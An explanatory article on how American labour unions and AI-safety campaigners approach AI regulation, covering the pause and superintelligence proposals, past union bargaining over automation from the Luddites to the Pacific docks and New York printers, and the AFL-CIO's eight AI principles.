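# Labour unions, AI regulation and the campaigns for AI safety and a pause

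## Who the unions and the AI-safety campaigners are

A labour union is an organisation of workers that negotiates with employers over pay, hours and conditions, and lobbies governments for its members. Unions in the United States now negotiate and lobby over artificial intelligence, because employers already use it to hire, schedule, monitor and dismiss people. The AI-safety campaigners, a younger set of organisations, fear catastrophe from systems more capable than today's, such as an AI that escapes human control or one that helps somebody build a biological weapon. Unions and campaigners both want governments to set limits on AI, and in 2026 a few unions signed a text that campaigners had organised. However, the two groups often want different limits, which would apply to different companies.

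### The structure of American labour

A union member usually belongs to a local, which covers one workplace or district. The local is part of a national union, and most national unions belong to the American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations (AFL-CIO). Two rival federations merged to form it in 1955. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reports that the federation had 65 unions with nearly 15 million workers in April 2026. Its president is Liz Shuler, a member of the electricians' union. Delegates re-elected her unopposed at its convention in June 2026, according to People's World's *Labor jumps full force into 2026 election battles* (2026).

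The member unions, or affiliates, send delegates to that convention in proportion to their size, and the delegates vote on policy. The federation has little other power over its affiliates. It can expel a union for corruption and settle disputes over which union may organise which workers, but it cannot write an affiliate's contracts or dictate its view of AI. Shuler's statements therefore reflect what the federation's leadership and convention have agreed, and an affiliate may go further, stay silent or take a different position.

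The federation does much of its political work through state federations and local bodies called central labour councils. In *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, Shuler told Mueller that unions would use the councils to send members to their state legislatures over AI, since she expected little from Washington. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, or Tech Institute, is the federation's centre for technology policy. The AFL-CIO reported in The Contrarian's *America's Workers Are Fighting Back* that the federation set up a State Federation AI Task Force with the institute's support, in which state leaders work together on AI bills.

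The AFL-CIO's largest affiliate, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), has two million members, including care workers, cleaners and airport staff. The SEIU, the Teamsters and several other unions left the federation in 2005, complaining that it spent too much on lobbying in Washington and too little on recruiting members. The SEIU rejoined in January 2025 (Boak, 2025, *Service workers SEIU union rejoins AFL-CIO after 20 years*). The union's own announcement, *SEIU just joined the AFL-CIO!* (Abrams, 2025), put the federation at 13 million members, so the SEIU accounts for most of the growth to the "nearly 15 million" in the AFL-CIO's *2025 Year-End Report* (2025). The next largest affiliates are the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), with nearly 1.9 million members (Sparks, 2026, *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*), and AFSCME, a union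 of state and local government employees.

Two very large unions remain outside the AFL-CIO. The National Education Association (NEA) is the biggest union in the country. KJZZ's *New teachers union president wants to steer educators away from partisan politics* (2026) puts its membership at 3 million, and Sparks puts it at 2.8 million. The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, which began with wagon drivers and now organises truckers, parcel workers and warehouse staff, claims 1.3 million members across North America in a 2026 release. Both unions were independent in January 2025, as was the Carpenters' union, according to People's World's *After almost 20 years of division, Service Employees rejoin AFL-CIO*. Neither the NEA nor the Teamsters appears to have announced a national affiliation since.

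Some Teamsters and NEA members nevertheless have ties to the AFL-CIO. In New York, Minnesota and Florida the NEA and the AFT run joint state affiliates, so many teachers there are connected to the AFL-CIO through the AFT. In September 2026 the Oregon Labor Federation (2026), the AFL-CIO's state body, announced that the largest Teamsters local in Oregon and the Teamsters' statewide council had joined it, under an agreement that covered only Oregon. The AFL-CIO still doesn't speak for the Teamsters or the NEA on AI, and both unions have their own political interests. The Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, spoke at the Republican convention in 2024, and his union endorsed neither presidential candidate. The NEA's new president, Princess Moss, told KJZZ that she wants her union to stop aligning itself with a party, though the head of a conservative education think tank doubted that it would.

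### How many workers the unions speak for

In 2025, 10.0 percent of American wage and salary workers, or 14.7 million people, were union members, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The share was 20.1 percent in 1983, the first year with comparable data. Membership grew by about 410,000 in 2025, which People's World called the biggest increase in 11 years, but employment also grew, so the share rose only from 9.9 to 10.0 percent. A government shutdown prevented the Bureau from conducting its October survey, so the 2025 figures cover only eleven months and are not exactly comparable with earlier ones.

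The AFL-CIO alone claims more members than the Bureau estimates for the whole country, even before the NEA and the Teamsters are added, because the two counts cover different people. The Bureau surveys a sample of households and counts only people with a wage or salary job, while the AFL-CIO also includes retired members. The Bureau's figure is the right one for the share of workers in unions.

Unions represented 11.2 percent of wage and salary workers in 2025, including those covered by a union contract who aren't members. This limits what bargaining can do about AI, because a clause on monitoring software, for example, protects only the people under that contract. Workers without a union contract must rely on legislation or their employer's goodwill. Unions that want general protection have to go to legislatures, where they need allies.

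The membership is also very unevenly spread:

| Group of workers, 2025 | Share in unions |
|---|---|
| Public sector | 32.9% |
| Private sector | 5.9% |
| Education, training and library occupations | 32.5% |
| Utilities | 17.8% |
| Professional and technical services | 1.3% |
| Finance | 0.8% |

According to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, teachers and public employees are far more unionised than the analysts, programmers and bank staff whose work on a screen is closest to what current AI systems do. So teachers' unions are often involved in the politics of AI, and unions of software engineers seldom are.

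### The AI-safety campaigners and their three aims

The campaigners are non-profit organisations that rely on donations and work through open letters, advertising and lobbying. They have no federation and no bargaining rights. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, which was founded in 2014, is chaired by the physicist Max Tegmark and has staff in the United States and Europe. In March 2026 the newspaper Dawn called the institute well funded and reported that it faces hostility in Silicon Valley and the White House, where critics accuse it of "doomerism" that would hand the lead in AI to China. ControlAI, which started in London, lobbies legislators to ban superintelligence. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international agreement to halt the training of the most powerful systems.

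These groups pursue three different aims, which press reports tend to treat as one. The mildest is regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Companies could keep building these systems but would have to test them, publish safety plans or report accidents. The second aim is a pause, in which developers stop training more powerful systems until a set date or until safeguards are in place. The third is a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. The ban would not apply to weaker systems. Many AI companies say they support the first aim but reject the other two.

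The Future of Life Institute made the demand for a pause famous with an open letter in March 2023. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Work on existing and weaker systems could continue. The signers wanted the halt to be public and verifiable, and wanted laboratories to use the time to develop shared safety procedures that outside experts could audit. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to step in. Although more than 30,000 people signed, according to Dawn, the laboratories did not stop. The signers included Elon Musk, who founded his own AI laboratory soon afterwards.

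The Statement on Superintelligence, which the same institute organised in October 2025, is much shorter than the 2023 letter and in one respect more drastic, because its signers call for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only after broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely and controllably, and only with strong public support. The prohibition is therefore not strictly permanent, although someone who thinks these conditions can never be met would expect it to be. The Statement covers systems that nobody had yet built, whereas the 2023 letter set its limit at the best model of the day, so the pause it called for would have bound the leading laboratories at once.

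Unions had little visible part in either text. The signers who drew attention to the letter were technologists and scientists. The Statement's best-known signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. No union president was as prominent in the publicity. Union officers may be among the many thousands of signers, but both texts gathered signatures from individuals, so an officer's signature would not have committed the union. In March 2026, however, the AFT and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed the institute's declaration of principles on AI as organisations. Dawn describes the declaration as covering 34 points.

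Tegmark's argument to workers rests on the definition of superintelligence. He told reporters at the declaration's launch that companies openly say they want to build it, and that by definition it "can replace every human job". If he is right about where the companies are heading, job loss and loss of control have the same cause. But the argument is of little use to a nurse whose problem is the software her hospital bought last year.

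### Developers and deployers

That nurse's complaint is against a deployer, which in AI law and politics means the employer or agency that uses a system. The company that builds the system is the developer. A rule for one may not apply to the other at all.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest companies that train frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. These requirements do not apply to a warehouse that buys access to such a model, regardless of how it uses the model to manage its staff.

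New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in 2023, by contrast requires an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before its use. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool. These duties fall on the employer even if another company wrote the software. The law is one of the state and local rules that Hsu (2026) refers to in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, which reports that some places now make companies disclose their use of AI in employment decisions, but that regulation as a whole "remains patchy".

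Unions lean towards rules for deployers partly because they already know the deployer. Collective bargaining, the negotiation that ends in an enforceable contract, is with an employer. Hsu describes how the union National Nurses United protested against hospital software that calculated how many hours of nursing a patient needed, and so affected staffing. Some hospitals agreed to negotiate over the software, but the union could not get them to give it up altogether. The union and the hospitals could negotiate without the firm that designed the calculation. Broadband Breakfast reports that 95 percent of the workers in an AFL-CIO survey wanted a human to decide on hiring, firing and pay, which is also a demand on employers.

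All three of the safety campaigners' aims, by contrast, apply mainly to developers. The danger the campaigners describe could arise inside a laboratory before any customer has the system, so rules about hiring software would not prevent it. However, unions also make some demands of developers. In *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025), Kung Feng of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who studied unions' public statements on AI, says that unions broadly agree on giving workers a say in the technology's design as well as its deployment.

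### Three proposals called a "moratorium"

The word "moratorium" causes confusion because journalists and politicians use it for three proposals that would each stop something different.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training of more powerful frontier AI, for a limited time | AI developers |
| Data-centre moratorium | Building of new data centres in a town, a state or the whole country | Construction companies and their clients |
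| State-law moratorium | Making or enforcing of state AI laws, usually for a set number of years | State legislatures and regulators |

The 2023 letter used the word "moratorium" for the halt that governments should impose if the laboratories refused a voluntary one. A data-centre moratorium stops the construction of the buildings full of computers in which companies train and run AI. Residents often ask for one because of electricity bills, water or noise, without having any view on superintelligence. It would also delay buildings that store photographs and email, and laboratories could still train stronger models in existing centres.

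Unlike the other two, a state-law moratorium restrains lawmakers and so gives companies more freedom. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing AI rules for ten years, and several unions lobbied against the plan. Mills Rodrigo reports that the Teamsters called it a "power grab by Big Tech". A lasting bar of this kind is called preemption.

The headline "Union federation opposes AI moratorium" could mislead, because it would be true of two AFL-CIO positions that don't show its view of a pause. The federation fought the moratorium on state AI laws, which put it at odds with large technology companies. When Mueller suggested to Shuler after the June 2026 convention that she would not support a data-centre moratorium, Shuler answered "No", which put her on the same side as the companies that want data centres built. An electricians' union could consistently want data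 centres built, state laws left in force and the training of more powerful models paused, although a long pause might eventually reduce demand for data centres.

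## How unions dealt with new machines before AI

Long before AI, workers bargaining over new machinery asked for much of what unions ask for now: notice, money, retraining and a say in how the employer used the machine. The settlements usually protected people already in the job and did much less for those who might have taken it later.

### The Luddites, 1811–16

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who smashed machinery and signed letters in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had made unions illegal, so nobody could safely negotiate under his own name. The historian Randall describes threatening letters as a stage in many industrial negotiations of the period, because they let workers make demands anonymously. Within three weeks in the spring of 1812, a Nottinghamshire hosier, a Yorkshire cloth finisher and a Stockport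 cotton manufacturer each received a threatening letter.

Nottinghamshire's knitters objected to how some hosiers used the stocking frame, not to the machine itself, which was more than two hundred years old and which they worked for a living. These hosiers used it to make shoddy goods, such as stockings cut from wide cloth and sewn together, and paid less than the agreed rates. In a declaration of 1 January 1812, reprinted in the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, the knitters claimed that a charter of Charles II empowered them to break frames that made goods "in a fraudulent and deceitful manner". They also threatened to break frames whose owners paid below the agreed price, or paid in anything but coin.

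Employers understood this. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces a reward poster issued after a crowd broke three frames that same month. The workmen of the frames' master, George Ball, certify on the poster the prices at which they had worked and declare they had no complaint against him. The men may have signed to please him, but whoever composed the poster evidently thought the rate of pay would affect how the public saw the attack.

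The Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, wanted to keep out the shearing frame and the gig mill. For years they petitioned Parliament to enforce old statutes, including a Tudor ban on gig mills, but Parliament repealed those statutes in 1809. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) records milder proposals from the same dispute, under which employers would introduce the machines gradually or pay a tax of sixpence a yard on machine-dressed cloth to support men who lost their work. In the cotton districts around Manchester, weavers attacked steam-powered looms.

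Parliament responded mainly with punishment. It made frame-breaking a capital crime in early 1812 and, as The Victorian Web recounts, gave magistrates in the "disturbed districts" extra powers until March 1813. The knitters had also lobbied for a bill to regulate quality and payment in their trade, which the Commons passed but the Lords rejected. In January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York. Some Nottinghamshire hosiers raised their rates for a time, but the croppers lost their trade. By 1817, according to figures Thompson cites, 1,170 of Yorkshire's 3,378 shearmen had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work.

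### The West Coast docks: a price for the work rules

The dockers of the American Pacific coast, unlike the croppers, had a strong union and a contract. The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had won rules on how much cargo a hoist could lift, how many men worked each hatch and how often they handled a load. Some rules protected the men from exhaustion, and others simply created work. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the union's leaders, under president Harry Bridges, concluded that they could not resist new methods by "guerrilla warfare" indefinitely. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, writes that the union informally decided in 1957 to let employers "buy out the property rights" that registered dockers held in the rules.

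A first deal in 1959 gave the men a fund of $1.5 million for one year, and in return they allowed labour-saving machines. The two sides then argued about what exactly the employers were buying and at what price. They settled on 18 October 1960. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) sets out the rules that changed:

| Subject | Earlier rule | Rule under the 1960 agreement |
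|---|---|---|
| Weight of a hoisted load | At most 2,100 pounds for many goods | Same limit for loads that men built and moved by hand under unchanged methods; otherwise whatever was safe and practical |
| Cargo arriving by truck | Men set it down on the pier and moved it to another pallet before loading | Straight from truck to ship |
| Men in the ship's hold | Eight, of whom four worked while four rested | At least four; six to unload and eight to load if they handled cargo by hand |

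The employers also won a broad right to change methods. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), men had to keep working as ordered while a dispute went through the grievance procedure, except where health or safety was genuinely at stake. The union kept a ban on "speed-up", but the parties defined this as an onerous workload on the individual, so higher output from machinery or a smaller gang did not count.

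In return the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. With the earlier $1.5 million, the fund came to $29 million. The annual payment equalled about 5 percent of the 1960 payroll, or 21 cents per hour worked, when the basic wage was $2.82. If dockers stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could deduct up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of the $5 million.

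According to Keesling, $3 million of each year's money was for early retirement, lump sums, and death benefits, and $2 million was for a weekly income guarantee. A docker who qualified for the full lump sum received $7,920. The guarantee covered 35 hours a week at the basic rate, or $98.70 in 1960. If mechanisation reduced a man's work to an average of 25 hours, the fund would pay him for the other ten, or $28.20 a week. He would get nothing if his hours fell because a recession reduced trade. The agreement also prohibited layoffs due to automation, and the union and employers could together require older men to retire early.

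The fund never had to pay the income guarantee. Trade grew so fast that average hours stayed above 35 a week throughout the agreement, and in 1966 the trustees shared out the unused money. Keesling reports that 8,726 men received $1,223 each. That comes to about $10.7 million, though he gives the surplus as $13 million and does not explain the difference. His figures for cargo and labour show how late the loss of work came:

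| Pacific coast ports | 1960 | 1966 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo, million tons | 19.9 | 31.2 | 56.5 |
| Hours worked, million | 23.8 | 26.7 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 1.17 | 4.70 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.89 | $15.53 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $5.02 | $3.31 |

(The tonnage counts all general cargo and a fifth of dry bulk, and the dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation.)

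In the first six years, output per hour rose by 40 percent, but the dockers worked more hours than before because tonnage rose by 57 percent. Between 1966 and 1977 hours fell by more than half, mainly because of containers. A crane could lift in one movement what a gang had once carried aboard in pieces. Adjusted for consumer prices, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 1977, the cost of an hour's labour rose by about 80 percent. The total payroll fell slightly in real terms, but fewer people shared it and each was much better off.

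The employers gained even more, at least at first. Keesling cites one estimate that they gained a net $120 million under the 1960 agreement, and FoundSF puts the industry's savings at about $200 million. On those figures, the men's fund was worth between a seventh and a quarter of the employers' gains. The men also got wage rises, which took the basic rate to $3.38 by 1965.

The union's membership of longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). The union and employers achieved most of this reduction by restricting recruitment and encouraging retirement. A later assessment quoted in the American Journal of Transportation found that nobody had been laid off and that earnings had risen. But the 1960 benefits covered only fully registered men, which excluded probationary dockers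 and the young men who would have joined the register if the ports had still needed them.

In 1966 the two sides renewed the agreement for five years. The employers raised their payments to $6.9 million a year and the retirement lump sum to $13,000, but the union gave up the income guarantee, which had seemed unnecessary but was soon needed. Inland warehouses, often with Teamster labour, were packing containers that dockers had once filled by hand, and nobody in 1960 had settled whose work that was. About 15,000 dockers went on strike in July 1971. The strike lasted 134 days, with a break under a court injunction, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* calls it the longest longshore strike in the country's history.

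This time the union won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men and 18 for probationary ones. It also won a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed within 50 miles of a port, but a federal judge struck the tax down within months, after freight companies complained. The union could protect its members' income by contract but could not keep work on the docks once shippers could move it elsewhere. The 1960 bargain still binds both sides. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* quotes a clause that forbids the union to interfere with labour-saving devices, and recent disputes over port automation have taken that bargain as their starting point.

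### The New York printers: jobs for those who had them

New York's newspaper typesetters, members of Typographical Union No. 6 ("Big Six"), held out longer than the dockers. They worked on Linotypes, machines that cast each line of type in hot metal. In 1962–63 they were at the centre of a 114-day newspaper strike, and in 1965 the publishers bargained away the right to introduce new forms of automation, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*. The title refers to paying printers to set advertisements that the newspaper had already received in finished form.

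The union's president, Bertram Powers, was willing to accept a computer at a price. Time's *Newspapers* reported that when the New York Post installed one that could prepare copy about ten times as fast as a Linotype operator, he demanded half of the wage savings. The owner, Dorothy Schiff, said that her struggling paper could not pay and got rid of the machine. Time's *Unions* described alarm at the Newspaper Guild, the journalists' union, whose members would also lose their jobs if a paper closed. Blocking the machine to benefit the printers might therefore harm another union's members.

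Powers's position depended on the publishers being unable to print without his members. In May 1974 his members struck the Daily News and found that the paper could now produce two million copies a day with every printer on strike, according to an account reproduced by History of Information. On 29 July he settled with the Times, the Daily News and other papers. The publishers could automate typesetting as they wished, and in exchange they guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The Times set its last Linotype issue on 2 July 1978, and many of its printers retrained to paste up pages.

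Because the guarantee covered only named individuals, the publishers did not have to replace a printer who retired or took a payment to leave. The craft shrank with each departure, and the national typographical union merged into the Communications Workers of America in 1987. In *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, the historian Joshua Freeman studied printers, dockers and three other groups of New York workers. He found that the unions of all five groups had some success in protecting members' jobs, but less in preserving blue-collar jobs for the next generation.

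### Automation as national policy, 1955–66

Some union leaders thought contracts could not deal with a change that affected whole industries. The most prominent was Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers and the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO). In April 1955 the CIO, which was about to merge into the AFL-CIO, held a conference in Washington to press for a congressional inquiry into automation, according to a review of the conference papers on the Marxists Internet Archive. Congress held hearings in October.

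Reuther told the committee about an engine-block line where 41 workers now did work that had once taken 117. Time's *Automation* reported, in a rather mocking tone, that he warned of "mass unemployment" and wanted the government to start planning. He did not ask Congress to restrict the machines. The subcommittee wrote in *Automation and Technological Change* (Joint Committee on the Economic Report, 1955) that no witness from labour or management had opposed automation. It acknowledged that older workers with obsolete skills would suffer and had a right to expect help with retraining or relocation. But it thought service industries would absorb many displaced workers, and it saw no need for broad legislation.

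The auto workers had meanwhile gone to their employers. In November 1954, 1,100 delegates adopted bargaining demands headed by guaranteed annual employment, and only three voted against the board's report on automation and the shorter working week, according to the United Automobile Worker's *A Program on Which to Build Our Future* (1954). Ford did not agree to guarantee a year's work, but in June 1955 it agreed to pay into a fund that topped up state unemployment benefits for laid-off workers. Other car makers followed. In March 1956 George Meany, the AFL-CIO's first president, defended such funds as a cushion for the whole economy. He insisted that labour would not resist industrial progress, according to Papers Past's *Another Industrial Revolution Predicted By American Labour*.

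Reuther wanted higher productivity to bring workers more leisure as well as higher pay. In June 1956 he announced that his union would seek a shorter working week when its contracts expired in 1958, and he called for a permanent committee on automation that would include government representatives, according to Papers Past's *Automation in U.S.* The 1958 negotiations took place during a recession, and the auto workers did not get the shorter week.

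Congress returned to the subject after unemployment had stayed high for several years. The U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) records testimony by the Secretaries of Commerce and Labor on bills to create a commission. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress began work that winter. Its fourteen members included Reuther, two other union presidents and the head of IBM. In their 1966 report, the commissioners argued that technology eliminated particular jobs but not work in general, and that weak demand explained most of the unemployment of the preceding years. They still recommended a guaranteed minimum income, public jobs for people who could not find other work, and two years of free education after high school.

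Congress did not enact the income guarantee or the job guarantee. Unemployment had fallen below 4 percent by the time the report appeared, which seemed to confirm the commissioners' diagnosis but made their remedies look unnecessary. In any boom, a union that relies on legislation to protect its members from automation may find that political demand for the law disappears before the machines have spread.

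### Norway and Sweden: a say before the purchase

Scandinavian unions sought to understand computer systems and influence their design. In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began a project with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped invent Simula, the first object-oriented programming language. Nygaard and his colleagues had planned to study the systems in several factories and report to the union, but they realized that a report would not make members better able to act. Instead, union members at four plants studied their employers' planning and production systems with the researchers' help and used what they learned to draw up demands.

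The project led to local agreements and then, in 1975, to a national one between Norway's main union and employer confederations. Employers had to tell shop stewards about planned computer systems early enough for workers' views to influence the decision, and in language non-specialists could follow. Workers could elect a "data shop steward" with access to the systems' documentation. Management still made the final decision. The agreement contained no payments or job guarantees like those on the American docks, so its effect on employment is hard to trace.

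In 1976 Sweden's parliament passed a broader law, the Co-determination Act, which took effect in 1977. It requires an employer to negotiate with the union before deciding on any important change to the business or to working conditions. If the local talks fail, the union can take the matter to national negotiators, and the employer must normally wait until they finish. The employer may then go ahead, so the union gains time and information but no general veto over technology.

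A right to early information does little for a union that doesn't know what to ask for. Nordic printing unions tried to fix this in the UTOPIA project of 1981–85, in which typographers and researchers designed page-layout tools together. The New York printers had accepted computers in 1974 in exchange for job security and had no part in designing them, while the Nordic printers wanted computers that would use a typographer's skill. But unions can influence design most easily where an employer or a nearby supplier is still building the system. A shop steward whose employer buys finished software from abroad can affect how managers use it, but rarely how it works.

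### From the Machinists' bill of rights to the Tech Institute

The International Association of Machinists, whose American members built aircraft and machine tools, combined several of these ideas in the early 1980s. Robots and computer-controlled tools were spreading through their factories, and William Winpisinger, the union's president, wanted national rules. In its Technology Bill of Rights, the union called for workers to share the productivity gains and to take part, through their unions, in every stage of the decision to introduce a technology. Communities and governments could levy a "replacement tax" on machines that put people out of work, much like the croppers' sixpence a yard. The Machinists also wanted to stop employers from using new technology to monitor individual workers, a demand that unions now make about AI.

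Congress never adopted it. American labour law already let unions bargain over the effects of new machines on wages and jobs, but employers could generally decide for themselves whether to install them, and a union that wanted more had to win it in a contract. Union membership was falling in the 1980s, and manufacturing unions lost many of the members whose strikes might have forced employers to agree.

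Outright opposition was rare across this history. The nine groups were the three Luddite regions, the dockers, New York printers, auto workers, Norwegian metalworkers, Swedish unions and Machinists. Only two of them, the Yorkshire croppers and the cotton weavers, tried to keep a machine out altogether. The other seven wanted terms for accepting the machines, although the printers held up computers for nine years to get theirs. These famous cases probably make resistance look more common than it was, because histories seldom mention a union that quietly accepted a machine. *The Impact of Collective Bargaining on Management* (1960), by Sumner Slichter, James Healy and Robert Livernash, examined American unions much more widely and found that willing acceptance was the most common policy towards technical change.

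The AFL-CIO took up the question again in 2017, when its convention delegates created a Commission on the Future of Work and Unions. Union leaders on the commission heard from researchers, employers and workers, and published their report in September 2019. They argued that technology has no fixed effect on jobs, and that the outcome depends on who makes the decisions and whether workers can bargain over them. They wanted unions to get involved while companies and publicly funded researchers were still developing a technology, as well as when an employer installed it.

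Affiliates had few technical staff of their own for that work, so the federation launched its Tech Institute in January 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute, with Amanda Ballantyne as its director, was meant to give unions expertise on new technology and connect them with the universities and companies developing it.

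## What the AFL-CIO asks for

The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a four-page paper dated 15 October, brought the federation's demands on AI into one document nearly five years after it launched the Tech Institute. The paper sets out eight principles for employers, AI companies and governments, and the federation has campaigned on them ever since under the name Workers First Initiative on AI. The principles are aims for bargaining and lobbying. They include no definitions, sums of money, deadlines or named enforcement agency, so a state legislator who agreed with all eight would still have to draft most of the legislation.

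### The eight principles

The federation seldom specifies what kind of law would put a principle into effect, so the last column of this table gives the likeliest.

| Principle | Who would have the duty | Likely legal instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Labour rights and collective bargaining | Employers | Union contracts; changes to labour law |
| 2. Guardrails against harmful uses at work | Employers, public and private | Laws on employment and privacy |
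| 3. Copyright and intellectual property | Developers | Copyright law; laws on the use of a person's voice and likeness |
| 4. Training | Employers and governments | Apprenticeships run jointly with unions; public funding |
| 5. Worker voice in research | Governments and the researchers they fund | Conditions on research grants |
| 6. Transparency and accountability | Employers and developers | Disclosure rules; liability with financial penalties |
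| 7. Government purchasing | Public agencies | Procurement rules; public-sector contracts |
| 8. Civil rights and democracy | Employers; unclear for deepfakes | Anti-discrimination law; election law |

Under the first principle, employers would negotiate with unions before adopting new technology. The federation complains that employers impose it, sometimes to weaken a union, and describes surveillance systems that alert managers when people talk in a bathroom or say the word "union". It also wants workers who lose their jobs to AI to get advance notice, income support and retraining. The federation doesn't say what should happen if the two sides fail to agree. American employers can generally go ahead once talks deadlock, much as Swedish employers can under the Co-determination Act, so a duty to negotiate might delay a system without changing it. The federation also doesn't say how much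 notice workers should get. Federal law requires larger employers to give 60 days' warning of a plant closure or mass layoff, but a company that cuts staff gradually may owe no warning.

The second and most detailed principle covers employers' use of software to watch and rate their staff. The federation's examples include penalties for taking a bathroom break or not smiling enough, and pressure to work at an unsafe pace. Employers would have to disclose what data they collect and how they use it, and workers would have to opt in. A person would review automated decisions, and workers could appeal against those on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. The federation also wants the systems tested before and during use, but doesn't say who would test them. The consent requirement is the weakest part, because a worker who expects to lose her job if she refuses will usually agree, and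 the federation doesn't say whether an employer could make agreement a condition of employment.

The federation asks more of developers on copyright than on any other subject. It wants them to get explicit consent from creative workers, and pay them, before training AI on their work. In film and television, however, the studio usually owns the copyright and could license a film for training without asking the actors or writers. The actors and writers might still gain, because many of the more than 5 million people who work in film, television, music and other creative fields get part of their pay, health insurance and pensions from the sale and licensing of what they helped to make, according to the AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026). How much they would receive from a training licence would depend on their union contracts.

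The fourth principle responds to cheap courses that promise displaced workers a quick way into a new job and often fail them. The federation wants employers and governments to rely instead on apprenticeships and on programmes that unions run, usually jointly with employers. It says these programmes have a "proven track record" but cites no results. It also has a financial interest, since some of the money would go to its affiliates' training centres. It doesn't say who would pay, or what people should train for if AI is taking over the work in many occupations at once.

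The demand for a worker voice in research recalls the Nordic projects of the 1970s and 1980s. The federation argues that workers know what a job requires better than a distant engineer, and that new tools often fail because nobody consulted the people who had to use them. But it would require worker involvement only in publicly funded research. The leading AI laboratories develop their models mainly with private money, so a condition on federal grants would hardly affect them.

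Under the sixth principle, workers should get an explanation they can understand when an algorithm affects their job, and should be free to override the algorithm on professional grounds, especially where lives are at stake. The federation also writes that harmful "AI systems" must be liable, although a court can fine only people and organisations. It evidently means employers and developers, both of which it mentions, but it does not divide responsibility between them. If a hospital misuses a diagnostic tool whose maker gave poor instructions, the hospital and the maker can each blame the other. The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 8* (2026) does, however, oppose any arrangement that makes workers responsible for verifying that the AI is accurate.

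Under the seventh principle, public agencies would not buy systems that are unsafe or make services worse, and would negotiate with their employees' unions before adopting new tools. This may be the easiest principle to carry out, because a governor or mayor can often change purchasing rules without waiting for a legislature. It would also put some pressure on developers that want government customers. But it depends on public employees having a union with bargaining rights, which in many places they don't. Delegates at the federation's 2026 convention condemned the veto of a bill that would have given public workers in Virginia those rights, according to the North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*.

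The last principle covers two largely unrelated harms. The first is discrimination by race, sex, age or disability, which is already illegal whether or not an employer uses software. The federation argues that algorithms make it harder to detect and challenge. The second is political misinformation, including deepfakes, for which the federation wants "serious consequences". It doesn't say whether these should apply to the person who makes a fake video, the site that distributes it or the company whose software produced it. The constitutional protection of political speech would also limit any such law.

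### A worker whom software dismisses

Suppose a woman works in a private warehouse without a union. Software counts the parcels she scans each hour, records the gaps as time off task and ranks her against her colleagues. After three weeks near the bottom, she receives a dismissal notice that the software drafted and a manager signed.

In testimony to a House committee, Steffens described such systems as "algorithmic managers" and pointed out that federal laws on wages, medical leave and union activity apply whatever technology an employer uses. The woman may already have a claim if the gaps were legally protected medical leave, or if the company singled her out for talking to colleagues about a union. If she was merely slower than the others, she probably has none, because employers can dismiss most American workers without a contract for almost any reason.

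With the eight principles in force, she would have known about the monitoring from the start and given her consent. The company would have had to check whether the hourly target led to injuries. She could ask for an explanation of her ranking, and if the target disproportionately excluded disabled or older workers, she could bring a discrimination complaint. A person would have to review her dismissal, and she could appeal it. The federation's promises of income support and retraining would probably not help her, because they are meant for people whose jobs disappear, and somebody else will now do hers.

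The AFL-CIO asks for people to review decisions "meaningfully" but does not define the word. If a manager signs forty notices each morning without opening the files, a human has technically made each decision. A workable law would have to specify, for example, that the reviewer sees the underlying data, hears the worker's explanation and has the power to overturn the result.

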